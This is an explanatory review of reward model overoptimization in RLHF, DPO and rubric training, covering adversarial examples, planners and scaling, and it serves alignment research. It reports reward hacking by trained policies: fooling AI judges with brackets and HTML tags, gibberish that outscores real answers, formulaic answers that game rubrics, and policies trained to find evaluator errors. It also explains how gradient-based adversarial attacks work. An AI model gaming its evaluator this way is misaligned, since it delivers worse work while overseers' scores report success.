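Best-of-n would need more than a billion samples per answer to reach 20 nats, so in practice the compute required stops it soon after the peak in true reward, a limit that RL doesn't have.

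Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The RL formula can't be right very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse, extrapolated worse, or needed an extra constant.

Overoptimization sets in later with better proxies. β fell smoothly as proxy size increased, and training the proxy on more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

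### Comparing RL with best-of-n

RL needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to gain true reward and to lose it. A policy at 10 nats of KL could therefore be past its peak true reward with best-of-n but well short of it with RL. Without a penalty, RL's KL grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, as it does when successive updates are in the same direction.

The proxy score is a better common scale because both methods directly raise it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. But RL at first needed a larger rise in proxy score for the same gain in gold score, and it later peaked at a higher gold score. This comparison works only if both methods use the same proxy.

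### Why noise alone cannot cause the fall

The simplest account of overoptimization is that the proxy equals the true reward plus random noise, and that selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for lucky noise. This is regressional Goodhart. Let $X$ be the true reward and $Z$ an independent error, both Gaussian with mean zero. Among responses with proxy score $c$, the average true reward is

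$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=c]=c\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction of a proxy gain that is a gain in true reward equals the covariance of the true reward $X$ with the proxy, divided by the variance of the proxy. This is the slope of the best-fitting line. The fraction is one half if the error has the same variance as the true reward, and one quarter if the error has three times that variance.

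The fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score always means a higher true reward on average. Noise of this kind only makes the gains smaller. Gao and colleagues suggest that it accounts for the low value of α, while β must have another cause.

Their main candidate explanation is extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy inaccurately scores responses unlike those it was trained on. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data. The proxy would learn to reward length, and the policy would then write answers far longer than any in that data, even though the extra length no longer helps.

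Kwa and colleagues extended the noise result beyond Gaussians. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and the true reward is light-tailed but unbounded, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed enough, selecting for ever higher proxy scores eventually brings the average true reward back to the starting policy's level, an outcome called catastrophic Goodhart.

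Even then, true reward does not fall below that level. If the proxy's error is independent of true quality, a better response is at least as likely as a worse one to pass any proxy threshold, so selection can't favour bad responses. If a policy ends up worse than it started, the proxy's errors must therefore depend on quality, with bad responses overrated more than good ones. The anticorrelation that Stiennon and colleagues found is an error of this kind.

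### What a KL penalty does for the true reward

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their RL runs. When they added one, the policy stopped moving sooner, but the gold score at any given KL distance was the same as without the penalty, so the effect was like stopping the run early. Penalized policies reached higher proxy scores at the same distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

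Other studies find that a KL penalty helps more, though it can also lower the final true reward. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. A KL penalty alone prevented true reward from falling only at a strength of 0.2, which substantially lowered its final value. A penalty of 0.01 was enough when they trained five reward models and either used the lowest score or reduced the score more when the models disagreed more. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that PPO did much better with a KL penalty when trained on an ordinary proxy, but better without one when the reward model was designed not to overrate unfamiliar responses.

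Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared a reliable reward with a gullible one on the GSM8K arithmetic problems. The reliable reward checked the final answer and its format by rule. The gullible one was a rating from a small language model that had the correct answer in front of it. The table gives the true accuracy after training:

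| Reward, size of policy | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty was useless or harmful with the rule-based reward, but it helped with the judge. There, the larger policy failed almost completely without the penalty and improved greatly with it. Unregularized training led the policy to fool the judge with large numbers of brackets and new HTML tags. This pattern helps explain why developers often drop the penalty for tasks with checkable answers, and it suggests that doing so is risky wherever a model does the grading.

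The last column replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions of the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a proxy tends to be more accurate in these regions. Their proof assumes continuous actions, which text doesn't have, and they concede that a proxy could also be wrong in a flat region.

The same paper casts doubt on the idea that true reward depends only on KL distance. On the Reddit summaries, the researchers periodically moved the KL penalty's reference point to the current policy. The resulting policies had higher true reward than those trained with a fixed penalty of any strength, at the same distance from the original model. A KL distance that is safe for one model may also be unsafe for another. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), policies with 1 billion and 6.9 billion weights showed no immediate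 collapse at KL values where one with 2.8 billion was already severely overoptimized.

The penalty limits how far a policy can follow a bad proxy but does not correct the proxy (*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

### Preference training without a reward model

DPO and similar methods overoptimize even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarization models with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven penalty strengths each, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, though IPO was less prone to this. Runs with weak penalties often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and got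 worse over the rest of a single pass.

Gao and colleagues' RL curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the data don't show that the logarithm is needed.

The cause must be somewhat different here, since no outside scorer is making mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to the objective, which leaves most of the policy undetermined. In their example there are three possible responses, and the data contain two ratings, one ranking the first response above the second and one the reverse. If the first two start out equally likely, the DPO loss is lowest when they stay equally likely. A policy that splits its answers evenly between them meets this condition, but so does one that nearly always gives the third, unrated response and gives the other two equally rarely.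 In a small simulated problem, all three methods moved probability onto unrated responses.

### Rubrics and AI judges

By 2026 many developers were using rubrics as rewards for open-ended tasks. A rubric is a list of criteria for each prompt, and a language model acts as the judge, checking which of them a response meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight model on medical rubrics with a weaker judge. Every 20 steps, they graded the model on different medical questions with both that judge and a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

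The stronger judge is also an imperfect measure of true reward. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in this judge would shift its whole curve up or down, but could not make it bend downwards while the other rises. They acknowledge that a bias that changes with the policy could do this, so they also checked the policy's outputs and found them drifting towards templates.

The fall in true reward is not inevitable. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same medical training with a weak judge and a strong one. On an independent health benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. But the strong judge applied the same rubrics, which were incomplete. Judges who saw no rubric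 preferred the original model, because training had made the answers more complete but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A benchmark built on rubrics would tend to miss some of these declines in quality.

### How far the data allow training to go

If the peak depends on the quality of the proxy, more preference data should move it further out. Aouad and colleagues worked out how far in a simplified model. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true rewards, $K$ the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and $p$ the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Then the gain in true reward is at most

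$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part with $K$ is the square-root ceiling for Gaussian rewards. The other part comes from counting responses. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which on average at most $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so no policy can do better than pick the best of roughly $2pM$ random draws. The best of that many Gaussian draws averages at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons comes within a constant factor of this limit.

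In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. If $p$ is 1%, 100,000 comparisons support a budget of about 7.6 nats and a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million support 9.9 nats and 4.5 standard deviations. Ten times the data therefore adds 2.3 nats and raises the maximum gain by about 14%. A smaller budget leaves some of the available gain unused, while a larger one cannot help and, with an imperfect proxy, risks the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured.

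Nobody knows $p$ for a real task, so the formula gives how fast the budget should grow but not how large it should be. The model also treats each response's reward as independent of the others, whereas a real reward model learns features, such as correctness, that apply to responses outside its training data. Real proxies could therefore support more optimization than the counting argument allows.

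The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the best true reward from best-of-n closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit). $\log M$ had an $R^2$ of 0.990 and a straight line in $M$ only 0.571, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the thin evidence for the square root. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates RL, but they did not test trained policies or use human judges.

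Collecting new comparisons during training may extend the range with fewer resources. Gao and colleagues consider splitting a run into $k$ rounds and training a new proxy on the current policy's responses before each round. If every round followed the same curve and the distances added up, the total gain would be $k$ times the gain from one round. These assumptions must fail at some point, or the reward could grow forever. Gao and colleagues did not test how soon they fail.

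### How close to the optimum the damage begins

In these experiments, overoptimization begins long before training maximizes the proxy. Gao and colleagues' proxy scores were still climbing, roughly in proportion to $d$, after the gold scores had started to fall. In OpenAI's summarization work, overoptimization began at about 10 nats from the original model. A policy that always produced the highest-scoring token sequence from Kwa and colleagues' search would be about 1,340 nats away, and even that sequence may not have been the reward model's maximum.

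Training does not stop by itself when true reward peaks. One of the overoptimized policies that Stiennon and colleagues sampled was 250 nats from its starting point. Its summaries had fewer than 48 tokens, so this is more than 5 nats per token.

With a bounded reward, training can also come close to the maximum. Late in the medical runs by Yang and colleagues, the 8-billion-weight policy earned 98% of the possible rubric score on prompts like those in training. Premise 2 is nearly true there, but only in the sense that the training score was close to its maximum. The policy produced formulaic medical advice rather than the bizarre extreme that edge instantiation predicts. Many different policies could earn 98% from a lenient judge, and training reached one not far from where it began.

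Ordinary amounts of training can already make a model worse at what its developers wanted, so an argument that proxies cause harm doesn't need premise 2, though an argument that AI would produce molecular smiley faces still does. The curves are weak evidence either way about that outcome, since they track the average quality of short answers from fairly weak models. Gao and colleagues note that their policies were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that are.

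## Searching over inputs versus training weights

The overoptimized policies in those experiments mostly wrote padded, formulaic or inaccurate text, which is far less strange than molecular smiley faces. Searching over inputs produces bizarre results with little effort. It keeps a trained network's weights fixed and uses gradients to change the input until the output is as high, or as wrong, as possible. Training also follows gradients, but the results of input search don't necessarily show what training does to weights.

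### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a network gets it wrong. To make one, an attacker starts with an image that the network classifies correctly, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the weights, and moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which searches over inputs in a single step. It changes every pixel by the same small amount $e$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient for that pixel. On one photograph, changing pixels by about the smallest amount an 8-bit image can record altered a network's answer, although people could not see the difference.

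Their explanation starts from a linear score, $s=\sum_i w_i x_i$, where each input $x_i$ may change by at most $e$. A change $\delta_i$ in one input shifts the score by $w_i\delta_i$, which is largest when $\delta_i$ equals $e$ times the sign of $w_i$. Adding these up gives

$$\text{largest shift}=e\sum_i|w_i|$$

With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the shift is $emn$. It grows in proportion to the number of inputs, although no single input changes by more than $e$.

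For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01 and $e$ is 0.007, the score can shift by 10.5. If the score is the log-odds of a wrong answer, a shift of that size raises the answer's probability from 1% to 99.7%. Randomly raising or lowering each input by the same amount would typically shift the score by only about 0.03, because most of the changes cancel.

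Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by a quarter of its range raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though people could still read the digits easily.

Deep networks are only roughly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of many linear pieces and found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces. A path along the gradient-sign direction also crossed between pieces more often than a path along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The finding rules out the strict version of that assumption, but many small changes can still add up if the slopes stay roughly the same along the way, and the one-step method's high success rate suggests that they often do.

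The same arithmetic explains how gradient descent can bring 31 million weights to a tiny target in 44 steps. High dimension helps both kinds of search, so something else must explain why their results differ.

### How the two searches differ

The table compares an attack on one small CIFAR-10 image with ordinary training of an 18-layer ResNet on the whole dataset.

| | Adversarial example | Weight training |
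|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The weights | The images and labels |
| Free to change | 3,072 pixel values | 11 million weights |
| Conditions to meet | 1 wrong answer | 50,000 right answers |
| Free variables per condition | 3,072 | 220 |
| Objective | The same at every step | Varies with each batch |
| Starting point | A real image | Random weights |

The most important difference is probably how many images a change has to work for. A change to the pixels can exploit a quirk of the network that affects only that image. A change to the weights affects the output on every image, so a change that lowers the loss on one image may raise it on others. But having to fit many images does not guarantee a sensible solution, since 220 weights per image are enough to memorize random labels. Chinchilla had only one weight for every 20 training tokens, which left much less room for solutions tailored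 to single examples.

The objective also changes during training. Each batch gives a slightly different loss, and in RL the responses change as the policy changes. An input search optimizes the same fixed function at every step, so it can keep exploiting any flaw it finds.

The starting points also matter because someone who attacks a real image usually limits how much it changes, so the result looks normal and only the network's answer is strange. Without that limit, the input itself can become strange.

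### Why input search finds bizarre maxima

Training shapes a network's outputs on inputs like those in the training data, which are a tiny part of all possible inputs. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network assigned a chosen class, such as "cat", a probability above 90%. For standard networks, the resulting images still looked like noise.

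They then estimated the number of independent directions in which such images vary. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. They argue that a region this high-dimensional passes close to every image, which would explain why tiny changes are enough to fool the network.

A high-dimensional region can still have a small volume. No image can have a probability above 90% for two classes at once, so the regions for the ten classes cannot each fill most of the space. The estimate does suggest that a search for an image the model confidently classifies as a cat can succeed in almost any direction, and that hardly any of those directions lead to a picture of a cat.

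Input search can also find inputs that score far above any ordinary example. The model CLIP rates how well an image matches text. According to Salvatore and colleagues, natural images typically score about 0.3 against a vague description such as "an image of a cat". Their search found images that scored at least 0.6 against descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and all of them looked like noise. It also found such images for a prompt of random letters.

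This is nearly a literal case of edge instantiation, since inputs that score far above the ordinary range look nothing like what the description means. It supports premise 1 for learned scores but does not show that weight training reaches such inputs.

### Cases in between

Feature visualization inspects a network by searching for an image that strongly activates a chosen unit or label. The search doesn't have to stay near a real photograph, and without other restrictions the result may be meaningless to people. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) shows a mosaic of coloured blocks that an image classifier labels "tabby cat" with probability 0.99. In experiments by Salvatore and colleagues, only the most robust networks produced recognizable animals, and only for a few classes.

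Best-of-n sampling searches over a reward model's inputs, but it chooses only among n responses sampled from a language model. It can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was under the language model, so it rarely selects anything other than ordinary text.

Training a policy against a frozen reward model combines weight training with a search over inputs. The policy's weights change, and one set of weights has to serve many prompts. But the reward model's weights stay fixed while its inputs, the policy's responses, move towards higher scores. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) therefore treats the policy as an adversary of the reward model. The policy is a restricted adversary, because it normally starts out producing fluent text and learns only from the responses it samples.

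A planner is closer to pure input search. It looks for the sequence of actions that an evaluator rates highest, and it starts a new search for each problem.

### When a planner searches too long

Tian and colleagues studied planners that use a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. In each round, their main planner tried 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, and drew the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those. After each of the 30 rounds, the researchers ran the current plan in a simulator to measure its actual outcome.

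On a task of moving through a door between two rooms, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 rounds and 39% after 30. With 60 rounds, success fell to 28%. The predicted outcomes kept improving over the 30 rounds, but the final plans failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

This happened in only some of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner that the researchers tested. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

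On the two-room task, the world model's predicted outcomes separated failing plans from successful ones about as well as a coin flip. Restricting actions to the range in the training data reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%. Many of the failures therefore did not depend on individual actions outside that range.

An earlier paper, *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), found that on a maze task, a planner following gradients exploited errors in the world model, while one based on sampling showed practically no gap between predicted and real outcomes. Tian and colleagues also found no lost problems when they tested the sampling planner on that task. The two results are compatible, but sampling does not protect a planner on every task.

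Better evaluation of plans made longer searches useful again. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer actions from the predicted states, then penalized plans whose actions differed from the inferred ones. Success on the two-room task after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%.

### Turner's argument about evaluators

Alex Turner, who argued that RL need not produce agents that seek reward, draws a general conclusion about AI design from problems like these. In his example, an AI has an actor that proposes plans and an evaluator that estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the actor's only aim is a high rating, it has a reason to look for plans that the evaluator overrates, and it will prefer one of these to an honest plan for making diamonds whenever the overrated plan gets a higher rating.

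Improving the evaluator would remove some errors, but the actor would then search for the rest. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner says he is 95% confident that such errors will exist, because the number of possible plans is exponentially large and real-world tasks have no precise definition. He thinks developers should avoid this design.

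He illustrates the alternative with two children who behave alike at first. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard, and the other wants to work hard. As the first child gets cleverer, he notices that irrelevant things also raise his mother's ratings, such as spending time near a teacher she likes, and he starts doing those instead. The second child has no reason to look for quirks in the ratings.

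Turner argues that developers can train a policy with an imperfect evaluator without creating the first kind of agent. Training might reinforce computations about diamonds rather than ratings, as in his maze example. An error in the evaluator then affects the policy only if the policy's behaviour triggers it. He quotes Richard Ngo, who writes that the extreme optima of an objective are less worrying on this view.

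### Trained policies can exploit evaluators too

One reply is that a policy can end up exploiting its evaluator without having goals about it. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with no KL penalty to train policies against a frozen reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. Before scoring each response, they replaced its tokens according to a fixed rule that turned fluent text into nonsense.

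At the start of one such run, the scrambled responses averaged about −18. By the end, the average was +43.8, compared with +17.5 for answers written by GPT-5. All 800 test responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, although they consisted of repeated fragments of code and several languages. Random tokens averaged −3.4, so the reward model overrated the particular kinds of nonsense that training had produced, rather than nonsense in general.

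This result weakens the idea that having to handle many prompts protects weight training from exploits. The exploit worked on every test prompt, even though those prompts came from a different dataset than the training prompts. If a flaw raises the score on every prompt, a policy can exploit it no matter how many prompts it must handle.

The starting point still matters. An ordinary policy starts with fluent text, more than a thousand nats away from the high-scoring token sequences that Kwa and colleagues found. The scrambling removed that distance by making the policy start from nonsense. The experiment shows that RL can reach a bizarre maximum when a path of increasing reward leads there, but not that ordinary training has such a path.

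Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, compared ordinary optimization with a deliberate search for errors. One policy simply trained for three times as many steps as gave the best results. Another earned reward for responses that the target reward model scored above average but a second reward model scored very low. Human judges then checked how often the target model preferred a response that was really worse:

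| Target reward model | Overoptimized policy | Policy trained to find errors |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion weights | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 79% |

Depending on the reward model, the policies trained to find errors learned to repeat the prompt, insert gibberish into long answers or leave out punctuation. In a simulated setting, the overoptimized policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. These results support Turner's distinction between training on a score and searching for errors in it. But around a fifth of the comparisons went wrong even with ordinary optimization, and neither experiment tested what the policies were aiming at.

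### Search at run time

Another reply is that a capable model may search for plans while it is in use, whatever motives training gave it. The agent that learned Sokoban already does this on a small scale. Even an agent that really wants diamonds has to predict which plan will produce the most, and a wide search will tend to select plans whose output it overestimates.

If all the available plans are equally good and an agent's estimates of them have independent Gaussian errors, the agent overrates the best-looking of three plans by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and the best-looking of a million by 4.9. This overestimation is called the optimizer's curse. Turner accepts that it affects every agent that compares options, but says it need not be severe for an agent that considers a modest number of sensible plans.

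Unlike an agent that wants only a high rating, an agent that wants diamonds would also have a reason to guard against its own errors, for example by testing a plan on a small scale or stopping the search early. Turner's distinction therefore still matters when models search at run time, but it offers less protection if the agent searches very widely or cannot check its predictions.

### Can training make evaluators robust?

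Exploitation would be less of a problem if evaluators had fewer errors to find. Adversarial training tries to remove them by combining the two kinds of search:

$$\min_{w}\ \text{average over examples of}\ \max_{|\delta_i|\le e}\ \text{loss}(w,\,x+\delta)$$

The inner search is for the most damaging change to each input, and the outer search is for weights that handle that change. For a linear classifier with two classes, the worst change lowers every margin by exactly $e\sum_i|w_i|$, so training has to increase the margins without making the weights too large.

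When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit network with adversarial examples, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more, because random changes mostly cancel out. Van den Beemt and colleagues continued ordinary training for a million steps, and that didn't solve the problem either.

Adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 has improved substantially but remains incomplete. One of the more robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined classified 71% of images correctly under a strong attack, compared with 0% for a standard network. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which accuracy under attack levelled off near 90% as models and datasets grew, partly because some of the altered images also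 fooled people.

Their own study compared 36 image models. Models with ten times as many weights had attack success rates about 13 percentage points lower on average, while ten times as much training data was associated with a drop of only 3 points. These estimates do not fully separate the two factors, since larger models tended to be trained on more data. The attacks changed the images visibly, for example with coloured masks or blurring, and did not use gradients, so the study provides little evidence about deliberate searches for a network's errors.

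*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computation adversarial training took to bring a gradient-guided attack's success rate below 10% on spam classifiers of different sizes. Larger models needed more in total, but it was a smaller share of their pretraining computation, about 0.03% for the largest model and 0.3% for the smallest. No model reached the target when trained against a weaker attack that tried random tokens.

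Adversarial training makes reward models harder to fool but doesn't make them secure. Tamber and colleagues edited bad responses step by step until a reward model preferred them to good ones. Combining several types of adversarial training reduced the success rate of simple spelling and word changes from 93% to 63%. The success rate of word substitutions suggested by a language model fell only from 99% to 97%, although the average number of edits rose from 49 to 83.

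This could still help in RL, where the policy's search is limited. Policies trained against the more robust reward models stayed closer to their starting point, and an AI judge preferred their answers slightly more often. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the bad responses their attack had found to a reward model's training data and retrained it. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and RL could run for two to three times as many steps before the policy's quality fell back to its starting level. The procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

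## Whether larger models and more compute optimize harder

Most of the experiments described so far used models with fewer than 40 billion weights, and many used far smaller ones. Their results may not carry over to the largest models if scale makes training optimize harder. Optimizing harder could mean that a larger model or a longer run reaches a lower loss, moves further from the starting model, has better solutions within easy reach, or exploits more flaws in a proxy reward. These effects need not occur together, and in some respects a larger model needs less optimization.

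### Lower loss

Larger models trained on more text reach a lower loss, as the scaling formula fitted to models like Chinchilla describes. A larger model's best possible loss is also lower, so a lower loss alone does not show that the model is closer to its own optimum. But the formula suggests that the gap between a model's loss and its best possible loss shrinks too. With the 2024 constants, Chinchilla's loss was roughly 0.07 nats above the level that a model of its size would approach with unlimited text. With ten times as many weights and ten times as much text, which takes a hundred times the computation, the gap would be roughly 0.03 nats.

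*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, disclosed the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 onwards. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which was not in their training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

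The models' capabilities improved rapidly during the slow period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. The recent acceleration is less certain because the sample of code is small, and Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

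Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki on behalf of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He compared OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
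|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Pretraining loss is measured before RL begins, so it cannot reflect the RL that separates o3 from GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point difference to that RL. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores lower than both o1 and o3. One model can therefore have gone through much more optimization than another with the same pretraining loss.

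### Why compute is a poor measure of optimization

Training compute is no better as a measure. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, counting RL. A commenter points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

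Some of this progress has little to do with how closely training approaches an optimum. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed to reach a given benchmark performance by a factor of 12.0, and better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Better data changes the objective itself, so the same amount of optimization produces a more useful model. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than a frontier run of 10^26, so the split could be different at that scale.

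*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that algorithmic advances have helped builders of large models more than builders of small ones, so one can't neatly separate the effects of algorithms from those of scale. A tenfold increase in compute may therefore add very different amounts of optimization depending on the model, the method and the data.

### What more RL compute achieves

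Within a single RL method, the relationship between compute and performance is more regular. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the share of held-out problems that a model solves with a curve that levels off:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the computation spent on RL, $R_0$ is the success rate at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

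*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that runs with limited compute usually end long before the ceiling becomes visible. For these runs, a simpler law in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of percentage points fits about as well as a law with a ceiling. Both had an average $R^2$ above 0.99 within the fitted range. Their predictions for up to twice that compute were highly reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning.

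An example shows why a test at twice the compute can't settle whether a ceiling exists. Suppose a model starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 70%, with $B$ = 1. The last column follows a straight line in the logarithm of compute that touches the curve at its midpoint:

| Compute, relative to the midpoint | Curve with a ceiling | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34% | 27% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 57% | 57% |
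| 10 | 66% | 73% |
| 100 | 70% | 96% |

The straight line can't continue indefinitely, because no success rate can exceed 100%. If the curve with a ceiling is right, more compute brings training closer to a limit that may be well below the maximum reward. In this example, the model would still fail on 30% of problems however long it trained. The ceiling also depends on the training method, as it did in Cui and colleagues' work on entropy.

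A larger model gains more from the same amount of RL. Khatri and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts that uses about 17 billion of its weights for each token. It reached a higher reward than an 8-billion-weight model with one sixth as much RL compute, so the amount of RL would be a misleading guide to how well each model had optimized its reward.

### Distance from the starting model

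Longer RL usually moves a policy further from where it began, as it did in Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty. But a larger model may not have to move as far to get the same reward. The filtered model, the closest policy that always succeeds, is $\log(1/p)$ nats from a starting model with success rate $p$. That distance would be 4.6 nats for a small model that solves a problem 1% of the time, and 0.7 nats for a larger model that solves it half the time.

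Real training can move a policy much further than this minimum, so the calculation shows only that scale can reduce the distance a policy needs to cover. The changes inside the network can also be very simple. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, froze the weights of 18 language models and trained just one list of numbers per layer, which they added to the layer's output for every input. Across 17 tasks, mainly classification and question answering, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for a rank-8 LoRA adapter. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, the lists contain about 40,000 numbers and the adapter 9.2 million.

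The simple method stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the adapter on every model, the smallest of which had 0.5 billion weights. These results show no sign that larger models need more complicated changes, but the results do depend on what the model has already learned in pretraining. When Gröger and colleagues kept only the constant part of a trained adapter's effect, it preserved 92% of the gain on simple rules, such as repeating the last word of the input, but only 74% on arbitrary codes that the model could not have known.

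### Good solutions around pretrained weights

If a small change is enough, a random one might sometimes work. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this by adding random noise to every weight of a pretrained model. They define the solution density as

$$\delta(m)=P\big[s(\theta+\epsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\big]$$

where $\theta$ is the list of pretrained weights, $s$ the score on a task and $m$ the required improvement. The noise $\epsilon$ is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.001 for each weight in these measurements. For example, $\delta(0.05)$ is the probability that a random change raises accuracy by at least five percentage points.

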